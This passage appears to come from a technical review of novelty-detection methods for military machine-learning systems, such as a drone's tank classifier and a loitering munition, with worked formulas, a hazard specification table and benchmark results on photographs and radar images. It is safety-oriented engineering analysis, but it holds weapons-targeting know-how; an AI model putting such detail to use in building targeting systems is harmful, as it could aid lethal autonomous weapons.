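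Whatever the inputs, the method guarantees that the allowance will be large enough in a minimum share of steps, but only as an average over time. With the settings used in the experiments, the guaranteed share over T steps is 90% minus 21/T. At ten checks a second, the munition's 16-second dive in the previous section would have 160 steps, so the guaranteed share would be 77%.

### When the harm is a wrong target

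This approach needs a safety property that software can calculate from the system's state. Lin and colleagues also assume that the monitor has error-free information about the map, the obstacles and the system itself, which they say leaves object detection as a separate problem. For a munition, though, object detection may be the main problem. If the safety property is "never attack a fire engine", the monitor must determine whether the vehicle ahead is a fire engine. Its only source may be the classifier that has just labelled the vehicle a T-72, in which case the monitor would detect no violation.

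The munition's allowance for error couldn't adapt either. The racing car's monitor can compare each forecast with what happened a few steps later, but the munition gets no confirmation before it strikes of what the vehicle is.

Novelty is therefore still worth detecting when the harm is a wrong target. The model may cope with some novel inputs, but as Guérin and colleagues note, it can't correctly classify a new kind of object because it has no label for it.

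This reply has limits. The classifier may still recognise a T-72 in snow, much as the cartpole controller still worked with a different pole. A wrong label can also be harmless. If the classifier calls a fire engine a ZIL-131, a munition that attacks only tanks will not attack it. The experiment with dogs and cats also shows that a detector can miss the objects the reply needs it to catch.

Software can predict some of the harms a weapon could do. For example, it can forecast whether a drone will leave its assigned area, or come too close to a stored no-strike location or to friendly troops who transmit their positions. Predicting these violations is better than looking for unusual inputs, because it addresses the harm directly and ignores unusual inputs that don't matter.

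### A specification for a drone's vehicle classifier

Suppose a small drone labels vehicles as T-72, BMP-2 or ZIL-131 from camera images. It sends the positions of T-72s and BMP-2s to a strike team and ignores trucks. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024), which specifies a system for spotting intruding drones, suggests how to start. Its developers listed the environmental conditions, the moving objects, the fixed scenery and the attributes of each, such as the sun's position in the sky. They did this first for the whole system and then for the model. A similar exercise for the vehicle classifier might produce this table, in which the numbers are invented:

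| What the drone meets | Treatment | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Height outside 20–50 m, or camera tilted more than 10° | Flag | Design-domain monitor using the altimeter and camera mount |
| Height above 35 m within an hour of sunset | Flag, since no test flight covered the combination | Design-domain monitor using the altimeter and clock |
| Dirty lens, heavy blur or sensor noise | Flag | Camera self-test and image statistics |
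| Snow on the ground | Flag until tests show that accuracy holds | Operator's weather entry and image statistics |
| Mud or new paint on a listed vehicle | Tolerate if accuracy holds in tests | None; any flag is a false alarm |
| Unlisted vehicle labelled T-72 or BMP-2 | Flag | Novelty detector reading the model's features |
| Unlisted vehicle labelled ZIL-131 | Tolerate, since the drone ignores trucks | None |
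| Vehicle that could be a BMP-2 or a ZIL-131 | Flag | Classifier's confidence score |
| Vehicle that could be a T-72 or a BMP-2 | Tolerate, since the team receives both | None |
| Course that will leave the assigned area | Flag | Safety monitor that forecasts the drone's path |
| T-72 in friendly service | No flag possible from the image | Position reports from friendly forces |

Several rows depend on whether accuracy "holds", which has to be defined with a number. Guérin and colleagues suggest treating a set of images as OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a level the user chooses. With a minimum of 80%, images at their first step of extra brightness would just pass and those at the next would fail. The rule applies to groups of images, so it can't run on board, but developers can use it at this stage. They can collect images of muddy tanks, measure the classifier's accuracy on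 them and decide whether the detector should flag them.

The most important row is the one on unlisted vehicles labelled as targets, and catching that error relies on the least dependable monitor. Developers can reduce this reliance by training the classifier on buses, fire engines and other common vehicles under a fourth label, "other". Li and colleagues list such a class among the measures that don't solve the underlying problem, so it would probably help most with vehicles the developers had thought of.

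Each row marked "flag" needs its own test set and miss rate. If a test contained 900 images from a dirty lens and 100 of unlisted vehicles, a check that caught all the dirty-lens images and missed all the unlisted vehicles would have an overall miss rate of only 10%.

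## Choosing a way to score novelty

The hardest case in the drone's specification is an unlisted vehicle that the classifier labels a T-72 or a BMP-2. Published formulas for scoring novelty differ mainly in whether they use the classifier's output, its internal features, the raw image or a second model. If a supplier delivers a sealed classifier that reports only labels and percentages, the developer cannot use any score that requires logits or internal features.

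### Scores from the classifier's output

The simplest score is 1 minus the highest softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. It needs only the classifier's output probabilities. It works when an unfamiliar object resembles several classes a little, so that no logit is far above the others.

The energy score uses the logits themselves. For three classes with logits z₁, z₂ and z₃, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

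E = −log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

where exp(z) is *e* to the power of z and log is the natural logarithm. The largest logit dominates the sum, so the energy is roughly that logit with its sign reversed. Strong evidence for any class gives a low energy, and weak evidence for every class gives a high one.

Here are both scores for three images, with invented logits:

| Image | Logits (T-72, BMP-2, ZIL-131) | Top probability | Softmax score | Energy score |
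|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMP-2 half hidden by a wall | 8.5, 9, 1 | 62% | 0.38 | −9.47 |
| Fire engine | 4, −1, −2 | 99% | 0.01 | −4.01 |
| Bus | 12, 3, 1 | 99.99% | 0.0001 | −12.00 |

For the BMP-2, the three exponentials are 4,915, 8,103 and 3, which add up to 13,021. The top probability is 8,103 divided by 13,021, or 62%, and the energy is −log 13,021, or −9.47.

Of the first two images, the softmax score rates the BMP-2 as more novel, while the energy score correctly rates the fire engine as more novel. The BMP-2 has strong evidence for two classes, and the fire engine has weak evidence for one. Because softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, the BMP-2's close runner-up lowers its top probability, while the weakness of the fire engine's best match has no effect. The logarithm of the top probability equals the energy plus the largest logit, and adding that logit removes most of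 the information about how well the image fits any class.

In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles had a confidence of 100% on a familiar photograph and 99% on a picture of a house number. The two energies were −11.19 and −7.11, which are much easier to separate.

Neither score would flag the bus, because its logits look like those of an ordinary T-72. Li and colleagues found a similar case in which a network trained on everyday objects was as confident about striped textures as about familiar images, and scores based on its output did about as well as guessing. When familiar photographs contained several objects, the same scores also distinguished them poorly from unfamiliar ones, with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

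The energy score also has a weaker theoretical basis than its formula suggests, because ordinary training doesn't fix the energy at any particular level. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar images. But the usual training loss for an image of class y is −z_y − E, where z_y is the logit for class y and E is the energy, and adding 5 to every logit lowers the energy by 5 without changing the loss. Familiar images tend to have low energy, but a developer has to confirm this on the actual classifier.

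### Distances between features

A network's features, often several hundred numbers per image, tend to cluster by class when the images are familiar. The scores in this family measure how far a new image lies from those clusters.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the shape of a cluster as well as its centre. The developer runs the labelled training images through the network, averages the features f(x) of each class c to get a mean μ_c, and computes one covariance matrix Σ for the spread around all the means. The score is the smallest value, over all classes, of

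(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ makes a difference count for less in directions where familiar images vary a lot, and for more where they hardly vary.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, score a new image by its distance to the k-th nearest training image, without using means or covariance. They store the features of the training images and scale every feature vector to length 1 before measuring distances. The detector has to keep these features on board, but the method requires no assumption about the shape of the clusters.

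Two features per image are enough to show how these scores can disagree. Suppose the training set has four images of T-72s, two from the front and two from the side. Measured from the class mean, the front views lie at (−4, 1) and (−4, −1) and the side views at (4, 1) and (4, −1). The variance is 16 in the first feature and 1 in the second, so the Mahalanobis score for a point (x, y) is x²/16 + y². Assume the other classes have the same spread and lie far away. A fire engine lands at (0, 0), and a muddy T-72 seen from the side lands at (4, 2). Leaving out the scaling to length 1, the scores are:

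| Image | Mahalanobis score | Nearest image (k = 1) | Second nearest (k = 2) | Third nearest (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire engine at (0, 0) | 0 | 4.12 | 4.12 | 4.12 |
| Muddy T-72 at (4, 2) | 5 | 1 | 3 | 8.06 |

The fire engine gets the lowest possible Mahalanobis score because it sits exactly on the mean, which falls in the empty space between the two views of the tanks. The nearest-neighbour score avoids this mistake with k = 1 or 2. With k = 3, the muddy T-72's third neighbour is a distant front view, so the tank scores as more novel than the fire engine. A good k is therefore smaller than the smallest group of similar images that the developer wants to treat as familiar. Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for a dataset with 10 classes and 200 for one with 100.

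Lee and colleagues had a reason to expect each class's features to form a single cluster. If each class's features follow a bell-shaped distribution and all classes share a covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the softmax form. But a softmax classifier can also work well on features that are distributed differently. Sun and colleagues ran a standard statistical test on their network's features and rejected the hypothesis of a bell-shaped distribution for every class.

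The Mahalanobis score has two other known weaknesses. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) finds that it often fails on near-OOD inputs. Its fix is to subtract the distance to a single cloud fitted to all the training images, so that variation common to every class counts for less. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) traces other misses to the norm of the feature list (its length as a vector). Unfamiliar images whose lists have small norms get low scores, and scaling every list to norm 1 before computing the distance makes many of them detectable.

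With that change, the Mahalanobis score outperforms the nearest-neighbour score in every comparison in *Mahalanobis++*. Sun and colleagues had found the nearest-neighbour score better than the original Mahalanobis score, but they scaled their own features and called this a key to their method's success, so some of the nearest-neighbour score's advantage may have come from the scaling. A developer with access to the features can scale them and try both scores on them in an afternoon.

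Lee and colleagues improved their score in two ways. They combined distances measured at several layers of the network, since early layers retain details that later ones discard. They also altered each image slightly in the direction that brought it closer to the nearest class, which helped separate familiar from unfamiliar images. In one test, the two additions raised the share of unfamiliar images detected from 55% to 96%. Altering the images requires an extra backward pass through the network for each one.

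No distance formula helps if the fire engine's features fall among those of the ZIL-131. To measure how often this happens, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of images labelled as familiar or unfamiliar. Even with these labels, which no fielded detector could have, the classifier could not fully separate the harder unfamiliar sets from the familiar images. When they restricted the Mahalanobis score to the feature directions that best separated the two groups, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one unfamiliar set made detection worse on others, so tuning a detector on buses could make it worse at detecting tractors.

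### Reconstruction error and disagreement

An autoencoder is a separate network that compresses an input to a short code and rebuilds the input from that code. Its novelty score is the reconstruction error, usually the squared difference between the input and the rebuilt version, summed or averaged over the pixels. Developers train it on familiar images without labels. It needs no access to the classifier, so it suits a sealed product. *Reduced Robust Random Cut Forest for Out-Of-Distribution detection in machine learning models* (Vardhan and Sztipanovits, 2022) states the underlying assumption that unfamiliar inputs will have a high error because the network has not learned to rebuild them.

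Reconstruction error can miss a novel object, since an autoencoder that has learned to rebuild edges, wheels and flat metal panels may rebuild a fire engine fairly well. It can also miss small objects. If the vehicle covers 2% of the image, doubling the error on it raises the average error by only 2%, which a patch of rough grass could match. Reconstruction error is better suited to detecting a dirty lens or a failing sensor, which affects much of the image. Hendrycks and Gimpel attached a reconstruction network to a classifier and beat their softmax baseline on some tasks but not all.

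Other unsupervised detectors estimate how probable an image is under the training distribution. Li and colleagues show that this is the wrong quantity, with an example in which each input is a single number. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve of the same width centred on 2. An exact model of the familiar data gives an AUROC of 0.86, because it treats values far below 0 as novel, although all the values there are familiar. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, gives 0.92. A better model of the training images is therefore not necessarily a better detector, because the best score depends on where the unfamiliar inputs lie, and the familiar data don't contain that information.

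An ensemble is a group of models trained separately for the same task, and its novelty score measures how much they disagree. The score is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. Entropy is −Σ p log p, which is 0 for a certain answer and highest for an even split. If two models each give a vehicle a 50% chance of being a T-72 and a 50% chance of being a BMP-2, the average has an entropy of 0.69 and so does each prediction, so the score is 0. If one model gives 99% for T-72 and the other 99% for BMP-2, the average is still an even split, but each prediction has an entropy of only 0.06, so the score is 0.64.

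Disagreement between the models separates two cases that the softmax score does not distinguish. In the first, the image is ambiguous and the models give similarly uncertain predictions. In the second, the training data did not determine the answer, so the models give different predictions. A fire engine may produce this disagreement, but two models that both learned to label long, boxy vehicles as ZIL-131s will give it the same wrong label.

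Li and colleagues argue that the method also gets worse as training data accumulate. More data leave the models less room to differ, and with unlimited data their disagreement would vanish, even though unfamiliar objects would still exist. They demonstrated this with a statistical substitute for an ensemble, which used a range of plausible final layers on top of one fixed network. As the training set grew, detection worsened until it was close to a single model's. Separately trained networks could stay different for longer because their features differ too, but they multiply the computing load.

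### Training with example outliers

The bus in the first table got past both output scores because the classifier had learned to give it a high T-72 logit. Outlier exposure trains the classifier to make this mistake less often. The developer collects images of things the classifier should not recognise and adds a term to the training loss that rewards an even split of probability across the classes on those images. The original term still rewards the right label on familiar images. With three classes, the target for a bus would be 33% each. The closer the classifier gets to that split, the easier the bus is to detect from its softmax score.

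Liu and colleagues' energy version sets two limits. When a familiar image's energy is above the lower limit, training adds a penalty equal to the square of the difference. It does the same when an outlier's energy is below the upper limit. With an upper limit of −5, the bus's energy of −12 would add a penalty of 7², or 49, while the fire engine's −4.01 would add none. Unlike ordinary training, this fixes the level of the energy directly.

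Both versions require permission to retrain the classifier, and the result depends on which outliers it is trained on. Li and colleagues tried a related method, which adds an "other" class for everything else. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other", since they resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A drone trained to reject buses and fire engines might likewise reject a coach but accept a tracked excavator.

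Outlier exposure can also reduce accuracy on familiar objects. When Li and colleagues used it, detection improved on most sets of new objects, but accuracy on altered images of known objects fell by more than 10%. The network had learned to give low confidence to a wide range of unusual images, including images it used to get right. Liu and colleagues report that their version kept accuracy on ordinary test images about the same. That result doesn't show whether a drone would still recognise a T-72 in snow, so the developer should measure accuracy in snow, mud and dusk before and after the retraining.

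### Scores from vision-language models

CLIP and similar models learn from pairs of images and captions to give matching images and texts similar features. A developer can write a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a T-72 tank", and measure how similar each text is to the camera image. Maximum concept matching passes these similarities through a softmax, takes the highest result as a measure of familiarity, and subtracts it from 1 to get a novelty score. The method needs only the class names, so it works without access to the drone's own classifier.

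Softmax causes the same problem with similarities as it did with logits. Suppose a T-72 has similarities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.22 to the three texts, and a fire engine has 0.20, 0.15 and 0.12. The gaps are identical, so softmax gives both vehicles the same top value, 35%. The highest similarity does separate them, at 0.30 for the T-72 and 0.20 for the fire engine. In *RUNA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion by experiment and replaced the softmax with the highest similarity.

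Individual objects within street scenes are harder than whole images, because a tight crop around a small or partly hidden object removes context that would help to identify it. One method therefore combines features from the crop with features from the full scene, and tunes one layer on ten examples of each known class. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it missed 10% of the unfamiliar objects in one test, compared with 45% for maximum concept matching.

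A vision-language model appeals to a military developer because it has learned about fire engines, so it may have features that a three-class tank classifier lacks. It may have learned much less about the difference between a T-72 and a less common tank, or about how anything looks through a thermal camera. Zhang and colleagues needed extra tuning even for ordinary street photographs.

### Objects the detector never picks out

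Zhang and colleagues' method, like most for object detectors, assigns a novelty score to each box that the detector draws around a possible object. If the detector doesn't draw a box around a fire engine, the fire engine gets no score.

An object detector is likely to ignore unfamiliar objects, because training teaches it to treat everything it has no label for as background. In *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, Du (2025) trains detectors on artificial outliers, generated as features to avoid collecting real ones, and discusses the objects a detector ignores separately from those it finds. A test that counts only the objects with boxes understates the miss rate. If the detector draws boxes around 70% of unfamiliar vehicles and the novelty check flags 90% of those boxes, the system flags 63% of the vehicles and misses 37%, but a test on boxes alone would report a miss rate of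 10%.

How much it matters that a detector ignores an object depends on the platform's job. A munition that attacks only what its detector has boxed won't attack a fire engine that the detector ignored. But the air-taxi drone that checks a landing pad for people, or a ground vehicle looking for obstacles, could hit whatever its detector ignored.

Changing the novelty formula won't solve this problem. Developers can lower the detector's confidence threshold so that it draws more boxes, though some of these will be around rocks and shadows. They can also divide the image into tiles and score every tile, including those without a box. A second sensor provides a more independent check. If a laser scanner detects something two metres high on the landing pad where the camera model has drawn no box, that mismatch is itself a reason to abort.

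### Radar and sonar

The formulas for logits and features work on any classifier, including one trained on radar images or on sonar recordings converted into pictures of frequency against time, but the assumptions behind them may not hold for those kinds of data. A tank's radar image changes sharply with the viewing angle, so the features for one vehicle could easily form several clumps, like the front and side views in the worked example. That favours the nearest-neighbour score, or a separate mean for each range of angles, over a single mean per vehicle. A familiar tank at an angle absent from training may also look as novel as a new vehicle. Comparing the recorded angle with those in the training set, as Shaya proposes, would help tell the two apart.

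Sonar has a similar problem with its surroundings. Water temperature, depth and seabed type all change the returning sound, so a detector trained in one harbour may flag nearly everything in another. Scoring the background separately from the object would at least show the operator which had changed.

Vision-language models are a doubtful choice for either sensor because they learn mainly from photographs. Autoencoders need no labels, which are scarce for both sensors, but they may work poorly on radar images. These images contain speckle, a grainy random pattern that no network can rebuild from a short code. If the error from speckle is large, it can hide the error from an unfamiliar vehicle.

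### Controllers with a few inputs

Many models on military platforms output a number rather than a class. For example, a regressor might estimate remaining fuel, and a controller might turn speed and distance into a braking command. These models have no softmax probabilities or class means from which to compute a novelty score, but they may have only a handful of inputs, which makes it practical to score the inputs directly.

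Vardhan and Sztipanovits do this with a random cut forest, a collection of trees that divide the training data at random. To build a tree, the algorithm takes the smallest box that contains the data points and chooses one input to cut, with probability proportional to the box's length along that input. It cuts at a random place, then repeats this on each side until every point is alone.

The detector inserts each new input into the trees and measures how much deeper the other points become. A point far from the rest usually gets cut off near the top. If it splits from 1,000 training points at the first cut, it pushes all 1,000 down by one level. A point in the middle of the data may separate only near the bottom and push down one or two. The novelty score is the average increase over all the trees, and the researchers used 100 trees. The detector then removes the new point to restore the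 trees.

Training sets for controllers can be too large for this, so the researchers kept only the points that outline the data. They began with 1,000 random points, inserted the others one at a time, and deleted any whose score was below the average so far. This mostly removed points in crowded regions and kept those near the edges, reducing the training set from 367,035 points to 11,134, or 3%. They used the highest score among the retained points, 118.58, as the threshold.

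The controller in their first experiment braked a simulated car for a stationary obstacle 100 metres ahead. Its inputs were the distance, the car's speed and the friction of the road, and its training covered starting speeds from 40 to 70 miles an hour. In a normal run the score stayed below the threshold. When the car started at 75 miles an hour, the score hovered around the threshold at first and then rose well above it. When the obstacle was a person walking towards the car at 2 metres a second, the score rose only as the car got close. The car crashed in both unfamiliar situations.

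Checking each input against its range in training would have caught the speed of 75 miles an hour, but probably not the walking person, because the distance and speed were probably each within range and only their combination was unusual. The forest can detect such combinations. But the person's movement wasn't one of the inputs, so the detector could react only after that movement had distorted the relation between distance and speed, when the car had less room to stop. With the obstacle's speed as an input, the detector would probably have flagged the problem earlier.

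Under the rule for choosing cuts, a cut is more likely to fall on an input with a larger numerical range. Suppose the distance varies by 100 metres and the speed by 31 metres a second, while friction is constant in training, as it was here. If the road turns to ice and the friction coefficient falls by 0.5, the first cut will fall on friction with a probability of 0.5/131.5, or 0.4%. The detector would be slow to detect ice because friction is measured in small numbers. Developers should rescale the inputs so that important changes are about the same size in each of them.

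Vardhan and Sztipanovits also tested the method on simulated camera images, after training it on dry-weather images. It flagged heavy, medium and light rain, even when a single rainy frame appeared among dry ones. Because rain alters the whole image, this is little evidence that the method would detect a fire engine that occupies a few pixels. Both experiments used simulation, and the researchers report no false alarm or miss rates and leave comparison with other detectors to future work. The case for the method rests more on an engineer's ability to trace which cuts isolated an input than on proven accuracy.

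### Matching the score to the job

Combining scores may offset their separate weaknesses, but Li and colleagues found only a limited benefit when they put a Mahalanobis score and a softmax score on a common scale and added them. For some networks, the sum beat either score alone on textures, but it had no clear advantage on the other two sets of unfamiliar images. Larger networks trained on more varied data helped more consistently, although even with the largest one they tested, no feature-based score could separate some unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

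The developer of the drone's vehicle classifier can reasonably start with the energy and nearest-neighbour scores, since both can be computed on the existing network without retraining. If buses and fire engines still pass as tanks, their features probably overlap with those of tanks. The developer should then change the features, by training with outliers or using a more broadly trained network, before trying another formula. The table lists what each method requires. All of them also need a separate set of familiar inputs to set the threshold.

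| Score | Data needed | Access to the model | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | None | Output percentages | Flags ambiguous familiar objects and accepts confident errors |
| Energy | None | Logits | Accepts an unfamiliar object with one high logit |
| Mahalanobis distance | Labelled training inputs | Features | Accepts inputs between the clumps of a class; weak on near OOD |
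| k-th nearest neighbour | Stored features of training inputs | Features | Accepts unfamiliar objects whose features overlap with familiar ones; sensitive to k |
| Reconstruction error | Unlabelled familiar inputs | None | Rebuilds unfamiliar objects well; misses small ones |
| Ensemble disagreement | The full labelled training set | Outputs of several separately trained models | Models share the same mistake |
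| Training with outliers | Labelled training inputs and example outliers | Permission to retrain | Misses objects unlike the outliers; can reduce accuracy on altered familiar objects |
| Vision-language similarity | Class names, and ideally a few examples of each class | None, or the boxes from an object detector | Weak on small crops and probably on non-photographic sensors |
| Random cut forest | Unlabelled familiar inputs | None | Slow to react to inputs with small numerical ranges or to changes it can't measure |

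## How reliable detectors have proved in published tests

In published tests, novelty detectors do well on inputs that are plainly different from the training data and much less well on inputs that resemble it. No scoring method performs best on every dataset. In tests on radar images of military vehicles, one detector went from fairly useful to worse than chance when the researchers swapped the vehicles in its training data with the ones it was supposed to flag as new.

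### Photographs

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods under common rules. Many earlier papers had tuned their detectors on the same OOD images used for the final test. In the benchmark's first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), some categories appeared in both the outliers supplied for training and the test, which made the task far easier. Version 1.5 uses different categories for each.

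The table gives AUROCs on two of the benchmark's four collections. CIFAR-10 contains tiny photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The corrected Mahalanobis score is the version designed for near-OOD inputs. ASH, a newer method, sets the smaller feature values to zero before computing an energy score.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near OOD | CIFAR-10, far OOD | ImageNet, near OOD | ImageNet, far OOD |
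|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Corrected Mahalanobis distance | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| k-th nearest neighbour | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| ASH | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

ASH is the best of these scores on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. The nearest-neighbour score is the best on CIFAR-10 but does worse than plain softmax on ImageNet's near OOD images. Progress on those images has been slow, from 0.76 for softmax, the 2016 baseline, to 0.78 for ASH. At 0.78, ASH still ranks a familiar image as more novel than a near OOD image in about one pair in five.

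The gap between near and far OOD on ImageNet exists partly because Zhang and colleagues sorted those datasets by how difficult they were for detectors. For CIFAR-10 they sorted by content, with other everyday objects as near OOD and digits, textures and scenes as far OOD. The gap there is only two to six percentage points. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, softmax scored slightly higher on near OOD (0.80) than on far OOD (0.78). A developer can't assume that an input that looks very different to a person will be easier to detect.

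Changes to training helped in some cases. AugMix, which trains the classifier on blends of altered copies of each image, raised ASH's near OOD result on ImageNet from 0.78 to 0.82 and slightly improved the classifier's accuracy. Training with example outliers raised the near OOD result on CIFAR-100 from 0.80 to 0.88. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, the same method raised the near OOD result by less than 0.02 and lowered the far OOD result by about 0.01.

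The benchmark also has a harder test, in which blurred, noisy or restyled photographs of known objects count as familiar. Similarly, the drone's detector would have to accept a T-72 in snow while flagging a fire engine. Every current approach performed poorly on this test.

### Two meanings of one number

Papers often report FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. If OOD inputs count as positive, as they do in *OpenOOD v1.5*, FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs the detector flags when it misses 5% of OOD inputs. If familiar inputs count as positive, it is the share of OOD inputs the detector misses when it flags 5% of familiar inputs.

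The same detector can have two very different FPR95 values, depending on whether familiar or OOD inputs are treated as the positive class. Suppose the scores of familiar inputs follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of OOD inputs follow one with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The AUROC is 0.81, a respectable result for near OOD. A threshold of 1.64 gives a false alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 43%. Lowering the threshold to −1.29 reduces the miss rate to 5% but raises the false alarm rate to 90%. One paper could therefore correctly report an FPR95 of 43% for this detector, and another 90%.

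### Harder tests in 2026

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its OOD images from ImageNet's own validation set, so a detector can't succeed by detecting that they come from a different source. Across 21 detectors and several networks, the lowest FPR95 was 64.4%. Depending on the convention used, the best combination of detector and network either flagged 64.4% of familiar images while missing 5% of OOD ones, or missed 64.4% of OOD images while flagging 5% of familiar ones. Either result would be far outside the limits in the loitering munition's requirements.

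The ranking had also changed. For every network, a score from the Mahalanobis family was the best or within 2.3 points of the best. Scores from methods that reshape the network's activations, such as ASH, were the weakest group. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) reports that the ranking was also unstable among zero-shot detectors, which need no training on the familiar classes, and that the best one changed with the kind of image that counted as familiar.

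Tuning a detector on OOD examples can make it look better than it is. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reports tests of detectors fitted on several OOD datasets. Combining scores in more elaborate ways improved results on new images from those datasets, but not on an OOD dataset left out of the fitting. The detectors had learned to recognise particular datasets, which would help little with a vehicle that appears in none of them. A drone detector tuned on photographs of buses should therefore be tested on other kinds of vehicle as well as on new photographs of buses.

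Models that output a number instead of a class may be even harder to protect. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the physical properties of materials. Over 264 combinations of data and model, the median AUROC of every unsupervised detector was within 0.01 of chance (0.5), and the best detector averaged 0.531. Materials data differ greatly from the inputs to a fuel estimator or a braking controller, but developers of either shouldn't assume that a detection score that works on photographs will work on their model's inputs.

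### Radar images with withheld vehicles

*Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (Lee and Kim, 2024) reports the public test closest to the drone's problem. Lee and Kim trained a small network on some of the ten vehicle types in MSTAR and tested it on 3,502 images of all ten, so the withheld types stood in for the fire engine. The test images were taken at a radar angle of 17° above the horizontal, only slightly steeper than the 14° to 16° of the training images.

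The researchers compared ordinary detectors with their own version, which rescales each image's list of features to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then subtracts the features of training images of one known type from those of the new image. Because each list has a variance of 1, the variance of the difference is 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two lists. Two images of the same vehicle with a correlation of 0.9 give 0.2, while two unrelated images give 2. The subtraction should also cancel some of the background clutter that both images share. The detector repeats this for each known type and flags the image only if it fits none of them.

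The table shows results for the Mahalanobis score applied first to the features and then to these differences, using a quarter of the available training images. The 2S1 is a self-propelled howitzer, the BRDM-2 is a scout car, the BTR-60 and BTR-70 are armoured personnel carriers, the D7 is a bulldozer and the ZSU-23 is an anti-aircraft vehicle.

| Withheld types | Features: AUROC | False alarms | Misses | Differences: AUROC | False alarms | Misses |
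|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D7, T-62, T-72, ZIL-131, ZSU-23 | 0.91 | 15% | 20% | 0.87 | 12% | 11% |
| 2S1, BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60, BTR-70 | 0.45 | 14% | 91% | 0.63 | 17% | 65% |
| BMP-2, BTR-70, D7, ZIL-131, ZSU-23 | 0.72 | 10% | 60% | 0.81 | 8% | 70% |
| 2S1, BMP-2, BTR-70 | 0.46 | 0% | 99% | 0.87 | Under 1% | 98% |
| All except 2S1, BMP-2, BRDM-2 | 0.92 | 1% | 78% | 0.94 | 1% | 62% |

The first two rows use the same ten vehicles with the known and withheld types swapped. In the second row, the AUROC on features falls below 0.5, so the detector tended to score the withheld vehicles as more familiar than the known ones. After the swap, the nearest-neighbour score's miss rate on features also rose from 10% to 29%, and its false alarm rate rose from 37% to 59%.

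Lee and Kim's method raised the AUROC in four of the five rows, but a higher AUROC didn't always mean a useful detector. In the fourth row it reached 0.87, and the detector still missed 98% of the withheld vehicles. Withheld vehicles usually scored higher than known ones, but the threshold was too high to catch them. For each known type, Lee and Kim had set it at the highest score among that type's training images.

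This rule also made the results depend heavily on the amount of training data. With all 1,784 images of the five known types in the first row, the Mahalanobis score on features had an AUROC of 0.93, and the detector flagged 1% of known vehicles and missed 91% of unknown ones. With 180 images, the AUROC was 0.85, and the detector flagged 98% of known vehicles and missed no unknown ones. A likely reason is that a large training set contains a few odd images that push the threshold up, while a covariance matrix estimated from few images fits them so closely that any new image looks distant. Setting the threshold on images of known vehicles kept out of training would address the second problem, but it would not help if the score rates unknown vehicles as more familiar than known ones.

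### Does distance from the training data predict errors?

US Navy and Air Force researchers, with a contractor, tested out-of-distribution detection on radar images in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*. They trained 50 copies of a network, differing only in their random starting values, on SAMPLE, a set of simulated radar images that matches real MSTAR images of ten vehicle types. A nearest-neighbour detector, set to flag about 1% of simulated images like those in training, then scored the real images.

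On real images from similar angles, the classifier was wrong more often on flagged images than on unflagged ones in all four copies that the researchers examined closely. In the most accurate copy, it was wrong on 22% of flagged images and 8% of unflagged ones. Abstaining on every flagged image would have removed 56% of that copy's errors and 29% of its correct answers.

On other images, the flags were poor predictors of the classifiers' errors. One copy's detector flagged 92% of the simulated images without added noise, and the classifier was right on 92% of the flagged images but only 83% of the unflagged ones. On real images from a steeper angle of about 30°, the four detectors flagged between 82% and 96% of the images, while the classifiers' accuracy ranged from 26% to 81%, and the copy with the most flags was the most accurate.

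Across all 50 copies, the share of real images from similar angles that went unflagged correlated with accuracy at 0.36, accounting for about 13% of the variation. None of the other three radar sets showed a significant correlation. The researchers conclude that OOD detection can't serve as a proxy for a model's performance. Their results support this for a whole model or a whole set of images, but a flag on a single image from a similar angle was still a reason for caution.

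The study withheld no vehicle types from training, so it doesn't test the fire engine case. It does show that far-OOD inputs, which are very unlike the training data, can be easy to detect. All four detectors flagged all 7,200 photographs of small objects and all 7,200 images of random noise.

### Finding targets at sea

*Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) uses novelty detection to find targets, not to check whether a classifier has named them correctly. An autoencoder trained only on sea echoes and receiver noise flags anything that doesn't fit, such as a small boat. The network works with complex numbers, which record the phase of each echo as well as its strength, because phase helps to show how fast a target is moving.

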